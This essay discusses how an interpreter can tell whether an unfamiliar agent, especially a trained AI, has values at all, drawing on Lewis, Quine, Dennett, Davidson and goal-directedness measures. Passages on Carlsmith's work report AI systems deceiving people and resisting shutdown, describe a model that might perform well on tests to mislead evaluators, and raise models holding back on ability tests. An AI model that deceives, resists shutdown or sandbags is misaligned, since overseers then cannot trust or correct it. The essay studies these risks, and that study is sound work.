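# Recognizing an unfamiliar value system as values at all

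## What it means to find values in an unfamiliar system

A value system is a fairly stable set of priorities that guides someone's choices across many situations and that they value at least partly for its own sake. There is disagreement about what else having one requires. People usually recognize such priorities in one another easily because they share most of them. This is harder with a stranger whose customs are puzzling, and harder still with an artificial intelligence (AI) whose motives came from training and were not written down by a programmer. An interpreter is anyone who attributes beliefs and values to another.

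Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse. Its makers trained it to raise the yield, and it does so fairly well, but it keeps moving the pots so that no two of the same colour touch. Moving them reduces the crop. The AI does it every day, in every bay, whatever plants the pots hold.

Four explanations fit this record. The agent may value the arrangement itself, as some gardeners value symmetry. It may value only yield and falsely believe that disease spreads between pots of like colour. It may value yield and have no false beliefs about disease, but plan badly, sorting by colour because spacing the plants out would help them and colour is easy to sort by, without ever accounting for the effort that sorting takes. Or the movement may serve no aim and be left over from training, where pots of one colour might have held plants that shaded each other, so that separating them in the simulator earned a reward.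 Only an agent that values the arrangement for its own sake has alien values here, meaning values that the interpreter does not share and cannot at first see the point of.

### Why one action cannot settle the matter

An action comes from belief and desire together. A belief is, roughly, a state in which an agent takes things to be a certain way, and a desire inclines the agent to make things a certain way. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison when he finds Juliet apparently dead. He could still have eloped with her, and chose death only because he did not know she was alive. An observer who inferred his preferences from his choice alone would conclude that he would rather die than run away with her. In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, Hausman (2011) makes the general point that preferences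 determine choices only together with beliefs.

A numerical example shows how belief and value trade off in the greenhouse. Suppose moving a pot reduces yield by 2 units and a disease outbreak reduces it by 10. The agent believes with probability *p* that leaving two red pots together will cause an outbreak, and it also values keeping them apart for its own sake, as much as it values *w* units of yield. It then moves the pot whenever 10*p* + *w* is greater than 2. An agent with *p* = 0.5 and *w* = 0 moves the pot, and so does an agent with *p* = 0 and *w* = 5. Someone who sees the pot moved, even a thousand times under the same conditions, can infer only that the sum is greater than 2, not how much of it comes from the belief and how much from the value.

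Telling the agent's beliefs from its desires requires changing the conditions. If the staff give the agent good evidence that colour has no bearing on disease, *p* should fall, and an agent that cares only for yield should stop. If it carries on, it may value the arrangement after all, distrust the evidence, or reason too poorly to connect the evidence with what it is doing. Each test can rule out some explanations, but its result still depends on both beliefs and desires.

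Some economists have hoped to avoid these problems by treating a preference as nothing more than a pattern in what somebody chooses. Revealed preference theory, which began with a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, has come to stand for this view. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, defends the standard objection with the case of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because she believes it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably predict her later behaviour wrongly. A defender can reply that "prefers" is a technical word here and implies nothing about anyone's mind. That is consistent, but an interpreter wants to predict what an agent will do when its beliefs change, and the technical sense doesn't help with that. For example, "The agent prefers separated colours" accurately summarises the greenhouse log, but it doesn't indicate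 what the agent will do once it has read a textbook on plant disease.

### Goals, policies and utilities

A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. A policy is the rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, regardless of why. The greenhouse agent's policy has so far been the same under all four explanations. A reward function assigns numbers to states, actions or changes of state, and a modeller treats the agent as maximising their total over time. Engineers use one reward function to train a system, and observers may infer another to describe the trained system. The greenhouse company rewarded yield, but the trained agent may not pursue yield, and even a fully known policy is generally consistent with several reward functions.

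A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Hausman explains it with a woman who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Any numbering that gives higher lines higher numbers is a utility function for her. The numbers record each option's place in her ranking; they do not measure pleasure or usefulness, and nobody seeks them.

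Such a list is possible only if the preferences are coherent, meaning that a single ranking can describe the choices. Suppose the greenhouse agent will give up a litre of water to change layout A into B, another to change B into C, and a third to change C back into A. After all three changes, it has the layout it started with and three litres less water. Economists call such an agent a money pump, and many take the possibility as an argument that rational preferences are not circular.

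Coherence is a weaker sign of values than it looks, because an observer can create it by redescribing the outcomes. Circular preferences among layouts A, B and C stop being circular if "layout A, when the alternative was C" and "layout A, when the alternative was B" count as two different outcomes. Hausman notes that preventing this requires a substantive principle, and cites John Broome's, that outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. To judge whether a strange agent's choices are coherent, an interpreter must therefore already have a view about which differences could reasonably matter to it.

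A preference can fit with a person's other preferences without being sensible. Under the standard model of rational choice, a man who prefers a side dish of mouse droppings to carrots is irrational only if he also prefers being healthy to being ill. Some philosophers find this too permissive. Derek Parfit imagined a person who is indifferent to whatever happens on a future Tuesday. This person seems irrational however well their other preferences fit together.

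Recognising a value is also different from approving of it. The greenhouse staff can conclude that the agent values its arrangement, and that this value guides its conduct as steadily as their own values guide theirs, and still retrain it. They can also approve of everything an agent wants and still lose the crop because its beliefs are false. Keeping recognition and approval separate is harder in practice than in principle, since several philosophers hold that interpreters must use their own sense of what is worth wanting to find any wants at all.

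### Starting from scratch

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his history and what he would have done in other circumstances, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. The task is to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from the physical facts. Donald Davidson, who had named this task radical interpretation, was developing W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who must translate an unknown language from behaviour alone.

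Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts about Karl settle the facts about Karl's mind, and he used the all-knowing interpreter to make that question vivid, not to propose a method of investigation. An overseer, meaning an interpreter who is responsible for an AI, does have to investigate, but is closer to the all-knowing interpreter's position than a traveller among strangers is. Overseers can often copy a system, run it again from the same starting point, and inspect every number in its network. If the system uses language, they can also ask it questions, though they have to interpret the answers too. In the procedure Lewis favoured, the interpreter at first treats Karl's speech like the rest of his behaviour.

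Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not be enough to determine its values. Here, an interpretation assigns a probability and a desirability score to every complete way the world might be. In two possible worlds, the greenhouse agent receives the same evidence and does the same things, but in one, lorries carry the crop to market, and in the other, somebody burns it out of range of every sensor. A sensible interpretation might give the market world a probability of 9 per cent and a score of 10, and the burning world a probability of 1 per cent and a score of −10. A perverse interpretation swaps the two pairs of numbers. Both interpretations give the two worlds a combined probability of 10 per cent and a probability-weighted average score of 8, and nothing else about these worlds bears on the agent's choices.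 If every such pair is swapped, the wrong beliefs compensate for the wrong desires. The perverse interpretation then describes an agent that expects the crop to burn and is glad of it, but behaves exactly like one that expects to feed a town.

Lewis concluded that fitting a subject's behaviour cannot be the only constraint on an interpretation, and that interpreters also need presumptions about what a subject with a given history is likely to believe and want.

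Several interpretations can fit the evidence equally well for two different reasons. The evidence may underdetermine the answer, in which case one of the interpretations may still be true. Or the answer may be indeterminate, which means that no fact makes one interpretation true and its rivals false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts a dispute about this difference. Noam Chomsky objected that translators face only the problem every scientist faces, that more than one theory fits the same data. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point, because rival translations would still fit even if we knew the whole truth about nature.

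Underdetermination gives the greenhouse staff a reason to run another test, but if the agent's values are indeterminate, no test can help, and the staff must decide what to do with the agent without an answer. Lewis thought some indeterminacy was hard to deny. A compulsive thief's desires may be so confused that no interpretation fits them well, and different ways of balancing the constraints give different results. An agent whose pot-moving is partly like a preference and partly like a tic could be in the same position. But Lewis refused to accept that two different interpretations could both meet every constraint perfectly. If someone had proved that they could, he would have concluded only that a constraint was still missing.

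Malfunction raises a further difficulty, because a broken system may behave like a sound one with odd aims. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) describes a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state normally amounts to having a certain number in register 17. In one defective calculator, that state has different effects. Lewis held that this calculator still has the number in the register when it is in that state, because the best interpretation of the whole kind fixes what the states of each member are. Overseers can apply this idea to the greenhouse agent. If only one of a thousand copies separates colours, the likely explanation is a local fault. If they all do, the cause is something they share, which could be a value but could just as well be a leftover of training. It may also be unclear whether the relevant kind is the copies of one trained network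 or every system from the same training recipe, and Lewis counted such unclarity as another source of indeterminacy.

### Why overseers ask

The question is urgent because of the worry that training may produce motives nobody intended or would recognise. Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) examines the version of this worry in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, an AI ends up with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training. When the system becomes more powerful, or meets situations unlike its training, the same drives lead to catastrophe.

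The greenhouse explanations call for different responses. Evidence about plant disease should correct the false belief but won't change a love of separated colours. Better planning would help an agent that wants yield and miscounts its costs, but it should not be given to an agent that wants the arrangement, which would use it to separate the pots faster and resist interruption more cleverly. A leftover may need only a patch, or nothing, though it could reappear somewhere it does more harm. The staff can't conclude that the agent aims at nothing just because they find a jumble of crude heuristics inside it, since, as Carlsmith points out, human behaviour also comes out of such a jumble.

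Carlsmith calls any motivation "human-like" if it has human concepts at its core. An AI bent on making as many paperclips as possible would count, provided it meant by "paperclip" what people mean. Its values would still be alien in the sense that an interpreter could not see their point, but Carlsmith is concerned with strangeness in the concepts themselves. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it somewhere else. The greenhouse agent might likewise be sorting by an infrared reading that has matched colour for every pot in stock, and nobody would notice until a new glaze arrived. Strange motives matter to Carlsmith even where they have done no harm, because they make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new case.

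Carlsmith nevertheless thinks an AI with quite strange motives can be safe, depending on what people want it to do. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if people want an AI to reshape the long-term future according to its own values, small errors in those values may be ruinous. But if they want it to follow instructions and turn down chances to seize power, it only needs to distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones well enough in the cases it actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which still recognise most cats even though they misclassify doctored pictures that would fool no human.

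Motives of this second sort need not be goals. An agent that will not lie refuses to lie now even if it will tell five lies later as a result, so anyone who models it as minimising lies will predict it badly. For this reason, Carlsmith is sceptical of arguments that powerful AIs must pursue one fixed utility function in order to be coherent. In the greenhouse, an agent with the goal that like colours never touch has a reason to lock the staff out, but an agent with a rule against putting like colours together itself does not.

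The comparison with classifiers has limits, some of which Carlsmith states himself. An AI with hidden long-term aims might do well on tests in order to mislead the people running them, which a classifier does not do. Misclassifying a cat also does little harm. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable, since developers might train and test a system at the same level of ability they plan to use. His argument implies that misreading an AI's motives would do less harm, but that understanding them is still necessary. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep systems smarter than humans from seeking power.

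Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that he knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of alien goals. Systems had deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for goals an observer could understand, such as finishing the task or staying helpful. He warned that this could change fast. He also described a creeping sense of a "strange, alien mind" when he read the models' written reasoning in work on scheming by OpenAI and Apollo, a group that tests AI systems for deception. He left open how to interpret it.

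## Quine and Dennett: prediction is the only test, and it can leave ties

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if the best way to interpret it is as having them. In its simplest form, the best interpretation is the one that best predicts what the system does. If the hypothesis that the greenhouse agent wants like colours kept apart is the best predictor of what the agent does and would do, then that is what it wants, and no further fact about the agent could show otherwise. A drawback is that two hypotheses might predict equally well, and then no fact would make one true rather than the other. Quine accepted this consequence for translation, and Daniel Dennett defended a similar view of minds in *Real Patterns* (1991).

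### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". She has already worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no, so she points to a rabbit of another colour, asks "Gavagai?" and hears "Evet". She points to an owl and hears "York". A sentence's stimulus meaning, as Quine called it, is the set of stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree or disagree with it. He referred to stimulations rather than rabbits because he thought science had shown that people get information about the world only through their senses. As far as the translator can tell, "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning.

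A second translator writes down "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" instead. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every "Evet" and "Yok" supports both translations. The translators could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but a yes would not settle the matter. The second translator can take the words for "is the same as" to mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then a yes fits his translation too. One odd translation compensates for another, as wrong beliefs compensate for wrong desires in Lewis's perverse interpretations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a translator can always adjust the rest of the dictionary to fit.

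Quine called this the argument from below because it starts with single words. It doesn't affect whether whole sentences are true, since "Lo, a rabbit" and "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" are true on the same occasions. His argument from above concerns theories. Suppose two translators both accept a scientific theory A, and both know of a clumsier theory B that predicts the same observations. Both match all of the speaker's observation sentences with their own, but one then concludes that the speaker believes A, and the other that the speaker believes B. Quine held that if the physical facts don't settle a question, it has no answer. The translators agree on all the physical facts, because they share theory A, and still disagree about the speaker. He concluded that there is no fact about which theory the speaker holds.

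Quine's conclusion depends heavily on which physical facts count. He counted only the speaker's dispositions to agree and disagree. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that this makes the argument from above circular. If a correct translation only has to match observation sentences, then translation is already indeterminate before rival theories are considered, and if it has to do more, the argument fails. Other critics object that Quine's reasoning also applies to a speaker's own words, so people would not know what they themselves mean. An overseer who accepts Quine's reasoning can't settle the question by asking the agent what it wants, but one who thinks that facts about the agent's network are also relevant has a reason to resist that reasoning.

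The greenhouse agent might be sorting by colour or by an infrared reading, and a pot with a new glaze would show which. This uncertainty is ordinary underdetermination. Quine's case is different because no observation or question can decide between his two translations.

### What makes a pattern real

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could take the physical stance and calculate what its circuits will do from the laws of physics. They could take the design stance and predict its moves from its design, assuming that it works as intended. Or they could take the intentional stance, assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what it ought to do given those aims and beliefs. A player who takes the intentional stance can rarely predict the exact move, but Dennett notes that they can usually rule out nine legal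 moves in ten.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody would find by cutting an object open, but engineers can't do without it. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is defined just as exactly but has no use. Dennett accepts beliefs and desires for the same reason he accepts centres of gravity, which is that they are useful in prediction.

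Dennett explains what it is for such a thing to be real using a printed frame of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make a row of bars. Noise has changed some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but a description like "ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57 and 88" is usually shorter. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can produce that description. In his noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that mentioning the bars saves nothing, so he denies that the bar pattern is present there, even though the same program printed all the frames.

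On this account, a pattern's history does not make it real. Even if the greenhouse company rewarded yield, the agent does not seek yield if assuming that it does no longer shortens any description of its behaviour. The account also allows for values that nobody has noticed. Dennett points out that people would not see the bars if the same data appeared as a string of hexadecimal digits, and that expert chess players see arrangements on a board that novices miss. Creatures with different senses or interests might immediately see patterns that people overlook. An agent may therefore have an aim even if an overseer finds none in its behaviour.

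Two patterns can also be equally good. Suppose the greenhouse log has 1,000 entries, each recording whether the agent moved a pot or left it, so copying the log takes 1,000 bits. Marking one entry as an exception takes about 10 bits. The hypothesis that the agent wants to keep like colours apart takes 60 bits to state and gets 20 entries wrong, for a total of 260 bits. A rival hypothesis adds that the agent makes an exception for seedlings near the door. It takes 160 bits to state and gets only 10 entries wrong, also for a total of 260. Some of the entries that count as noise under the first hypothesis are part of the agent's aim under the second.

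More data would break this tie. If each hypothesis keeps its current error rate, the rival will be well ahead after 10,000 entries, because its extra 100 bits count only once. But two hypotheses could go on failing equally often, each on different days. Dennett accepts that two interpretations might then attribute substantially different beliefs and desires, and even predict different actions, with no deeper fact to make one of them correct. Fodor would disagree, because he thought beliefs were structures in the brain, written in a language of thought. For him, if two interpretations predicted behaviour equally well, it would still be an open question which structures were there.

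### Language models as a test case

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald apply interpretationism to large language models, which are trained on text to predict the next word. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances in which it can predict, and how easy it is to derive predictions from it. Gravity explains a falling apple better than a desire to fall does, because nobody can say independently when the apple "wants" to fall. A person's desire for coffee is a much better explanation, because it predicts that they will buy a cup, stop after several, and probably want another tomorrow. Predicting the same things from the physics of their atoms would be more accurate but far too laborious.

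A bad explanation can also seem good. Even if ELIZA, an early chatbot, passed as human for an hour, the user would be wrong to credit it with beliefs, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better.

Lederman and Mahowald think there is a case that language models pass the prediction test. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history might add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The model's training data and billions of internal numbers explain these additions, but nobody can easily derive predictions from them. Assuming that the model believes Lu is a professor gives most of the same predictions immediately. Attributing beliefs can even help when the model invents something, since a model that wrongly says Lu teaches at Harvard will probably also say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if the model's answers were wildly inconsistent on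 every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald also argue from naming. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone, so they take such cases as some evidence that the models have intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) also hold that meaning requires certain intentions, but argue that language models cannot plausibly have them and that their outputs therefore mean nothing. The naming cases won't persuade anyone who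 doubts that "Marion Starlight" refers to anybody.

The professor example is better evidence for beliefs than for desires, because it shows little about what a model is disposed to bring about. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), note that nearly every theory explains both beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but they regard it as an open question whether the models are disposed to act in ways that add up to beliefs and desires. They think this depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that promoting some goal best explains them, and they find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. It is also unclear which goal to attribute to a model. Frankish, in *What are large language models doing?*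 (2024), observes that we would take a person who wrote such answers to want to be cooperative, and asks whether the same is true of the models and, if they do act on desires, which ones.

### Measuring how well an aim predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and steps towards it 80 per cent of the time. The measure is based on how much better someone could predict the mouse's steps by assuming it is after the cheese than by guessing at random.

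The hypothesis needs to allow for imperfect mice. The procedure therefore considers every level of success that the mouse could have and, for each, takes the policy that achieves that level but is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. If getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1, each of these policies steps towards the cheese with probability

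*e*^*β* / (*e*^*β* + *e*^−*β*).

*β* measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At *β* = 0 it moves at random, and when *β* is large it almost always heads for the cheese. The best fit to this mouse is *β* = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.

The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( ln *q*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *q* is one of the policies just described, and *q*(*d* | *s*) is the probability it gives to the agent's decision *d* in situation *s*. The agent has *n* options each time, the sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over what it actually does. For the mouse, the first term averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing averages ln ½, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores about 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69,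 the maximum for one choice between two options.

Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and an agent always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental. The sign of *β* shows whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

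Overseers could use the measure to compare hypotheses about the greenhouse agent. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two places for a pot. If it picks the place that keeps like colours apart 95 per cent of the time, it scores about 0.49 per decision for colour separation. If it picks the better place for yield 60 per cent of the time, and the stakes are the same each time, it scores only 0.02 per decision for yield.

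A high score does not show that the agent values the arrangement for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent influences a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. An agent that separates colours purely as a means can therefore look exactly like one that separates them as an end. False beliefs make this worse, because the measure uses the real consequences of an agent's actions rather than the ones the agent expects. If colour has no bearing on disease, rearranging pots by colour cannot prevent disease, so the agent scores 0 for preventing it, even if prevention is its only reason for moving the pots.

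### Allowing for limited ability

An agent can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

If random stacking produces towers averaging 15 centimetres and a model's abilities would allow 17, then the model scores 0.5 when it builds towers of 16. A model that builds towers as tall as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it is clumsy.

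Everitt and colleagues estimated ability by breaking larger tasks into parts and testing each part alone. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully when building.

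In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which newer ones have since overtaken. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the tower task improved its results, but they remained far below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model.

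Ability and motivation are still hard to separate, much as belief and value are. The method works only if a model tries about as hard as it can on the short tests. If it holds back there too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A model may also score low because it is pursuing another aim. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measuring. They measured only how far each model pursued the goal in its instructions. The greenhouse agent would score badly for yield by this method, but researchers could not tell from the score that it was separating colours.

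### What stops trivial attributions

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. By this standard, a stone would count as perfectly satisfying a desire to lie still, and the greenhouse agent as satisfying a desire to make exactly the moves in its log. If interpretation required only a good fit, everything would have aims, and the word "aim" would no longer distinguish some things from others.

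Dennett's account of patterns contains one answer. He considers someone who names each frame and claims to have described a frame in a single letter. This fails because naming every possible 900-dot frame requires names 900 bits long. A utility function that rewards exactly what the agent did likewise contains as much information as the log, so it compresses nothing. The desire to keep like colours apart describes thousands of moves in one sentence and also predicts the next move. Millhouse (2021) proposes a related test, under which a physical system really instantiates a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation that finds the pattern in it. He argues that this test makes patterns more robustly real than Dennett's criterion does.

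MacDermott and colleagues instead exclude the agent's actions from the outcomes it might be pursuing. They concede that, given a wide enough choice of utility functions, any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness towards its own actions. They therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very insightful, so an interpreter has to look for effects beyond the text.

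Each answer leaves the interpreter with a choice. The interpreter has to decide which outcomes to measure, and an agent devoted to an outcome nobody thought of will appear to have no aim. Simplicity also depends partly on the language used. "Keep like colours apart" is short in English because English has words for colours. An aim that is simple in the agent's own concepts may need a page of English, and an interpreter who penalises long descriptions may mistake it for noise. This disadvantage is limited, because translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed amount to the length of any description. That amount hardly matters when the record of behaviour is long enough, but with a short record it could hide the values most foreign to the interpreter.

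### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. They first take the cheese out of the maze. Every route is then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so random movement is again as good as the best strategy. They accept that MEG gives a score of 0 when there is no cheese, but point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there. They think the verdict on the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

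A defender can reply that 0 is the right score in both cases. If every option leads to the same utility, the hypothesis that the mouse is seeking utility predicts its behaviour no better than a random guess, and the formula gives 0 however the modeller draws the causal diagram. The mouse may still want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that some chosen outcomes provide, and they say that a lack of evidence need not be a lack of goal-directedness. Putting cheese in the maze would test whether the mouse wants it. Interpretationists can say the same about wanting itself, since the pattern they are trying to describe includes what an agent would do in other circumstances.

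Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or an end to its hunger, and it may want the cheese now or only want to claim it for later. Experimenters can replace the cheese with mozzarella or a yellow sponge, but each test leaves finer distinctions unresolved. One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments illustrates the problem. They gave an agent in a simple grid world a goal region of up to four squares and had it follow the best policy for reaching any of them. As the region grew, the agent scored lower for its real goal, because more policies would have reached it. But the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function rewarding only those squares predicted its path well. When the procedure could choose the utility function, the score therefore stayed high,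 because the measure gave a higher score to a narrower goal than the real one.

Interpretationists can accept that some of these questions have no answer. If no possible test would separate wanting cheese from wanting this cheese, there may be nothing more to know. That doesn't help when a test exists but nobody has run it. Honesty and Carlsmith's "schmonesty" differ in detail, and the difference would matter a great deal in the first situation where they led to different behavior.

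Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, a model of one must include its model of the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This limits what anyone can compute, but it doesn't show that the mice have no aims. More generally, they conclude that a score describes only how well a modelling framework fits a system. A defender can accept this and still deny that the score is subjective. A car's speed also depends on what it is measured against, but once that is chosen, there is a right answer. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing systems in realistic simulations without trying to identify their goals. That could reveal dangerous behaviour, but overseers also need to predict what a system will do in situations they did not simulate, and attributing aims is one of the main ways to do this.

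When two interpretations predict a speaker's behaviour equally well, practical considerations can still favour one. Quine's translator chooses "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part" because that reading assumes the speaker sees the world as she does, and because it makes conversation go more smoothly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this Quine's version of the principle of charity, which Davidson later made a condition of interpreting anyone. This way of breaking ties is convenient, but it always favours the familiar reading. An overseer who relied on it would never conclude that an agent had alien values if a familiar aim predicted its behaviour equally well.

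## Davidson: an interpreter must find mostly shared values

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gave charity a larger role than breaking ties between interpretations. He argued that an interpreter has to count other people right in most matters to understand them at all, and he later extended the argument from beliefs to values. If the extended argument works, anyone who finds values in an unfamiliar system must already share many of them, and the idea of a mind with wholly alien values makes no sense.

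### Coherence and correspondence

Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* separates two parts of Davidson's principle of charity. The principle of coherence requires an interpreter to find that a subject's beliefs, desires and actions fit together in a largely rational pattern. The principle of correspondence requires the interpreter to find that the subject's beliefs are largely true, and that they are about the things that cause them.

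Coherence matters because beliefs come in groups. Ludwig points out that someone who believes there is a gun in the desk drawer must also believe that drawers open and have space inside, and that guns fire bullets. If they denied all of this, an interpreter would have no reason to think the belief was about a gun.

The interpreter can start from correspondence. In an example from Davidson's collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004), if the presence of a dog regularly causes a stranger to accept a certain sentence, the interpreter should begin by supposing that the sentence means a dog is there. She may need to allow for the stranger's ignorance. On a dark night, she can infer from barking that a dog is near, but the stranger can't if he doesn't know that dogs bark.

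The interpreter still has to use judgement. Davidson imagines that he and a friend see a ketch sail by, and the friend calls it a handsome yawl. Both kinds of boat have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. If his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses the word differently.

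An interpreter can therefore identify an error only against a background of agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) illustrates this with trees. If the members of another society seemed to have one false belief after another about trees, we would eventually suspect that the word we had translated as "tree" meant something else. Any one of their beliefs could still be false, but Davidson denied that most of them could be false together.

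Ludwig argues that experiments on reasoning do not refute the coherence principle. In one, people see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side, turning over as few cards as possible. The right choice is E and 4, but many students turn over E and 5. Ludwig replies that psychologists can call this a mistake only because they already take the students to have understood the task and to be trying to do it. He responds similarly to Stephen Stich, who, following Christopher Cherniak, imagines people who find our hardest inferences easy and our easiest ones hard. Ludwig argues that anyone who could not make the simplest inferences with a concept would not have that concept.

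### The argument against incommensurable schemes

Davidson's 1974 paper is about conceptual relativism, the view that different cultures or scientific traditions may organise experience through such different concepts that the beliefs and desires of one have no counterparts in another. Davidson noticed that supporters of this view describe these supposedly incomparable systems in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, held that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

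1. Conceptual schemes go with languages, so two people have different schemes only if their languages cannot be translated into each other.
2. Suppose we could translate nothing in some language. To call it a language at all, we would need a test for being a language that did not depend on translation.
3. One possible test is that a language organises reality or experience. But only things with parts can be organised. Someone told to organise a closet, and not the shoes and shirts in it, would not know what to do. If we can pick out the parts that a language organises, it must have concepts much like ours.
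4. Another possible test is that a language, or the theory its speakers hold, fits experience. But a theory that fitted all possible evidence would simply be true. An alien scheme would then be one that was largely true but untranslatable.
5. We do not understand truth in a language independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth to yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German. We therefore cannot make sense of a scheme that is true but untranslatable, or of total failure of translation.
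6. Suppose instead that we could translate only part of a language. To interpret the rest, we would have to work out beliefs and meanings together, and we could begin only by assuming general agreement. When a disagreement remained, no evidence could force us to locate it in the speakers' concepts and not in their opinions.
7. We could therefore never have grounds for saying that other people's concepts or beliefs were deeply unlike ours.

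Davidson thought that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it also makes no sense to say that they are the same. He therefore did not conclude that everyone shares one scheme.

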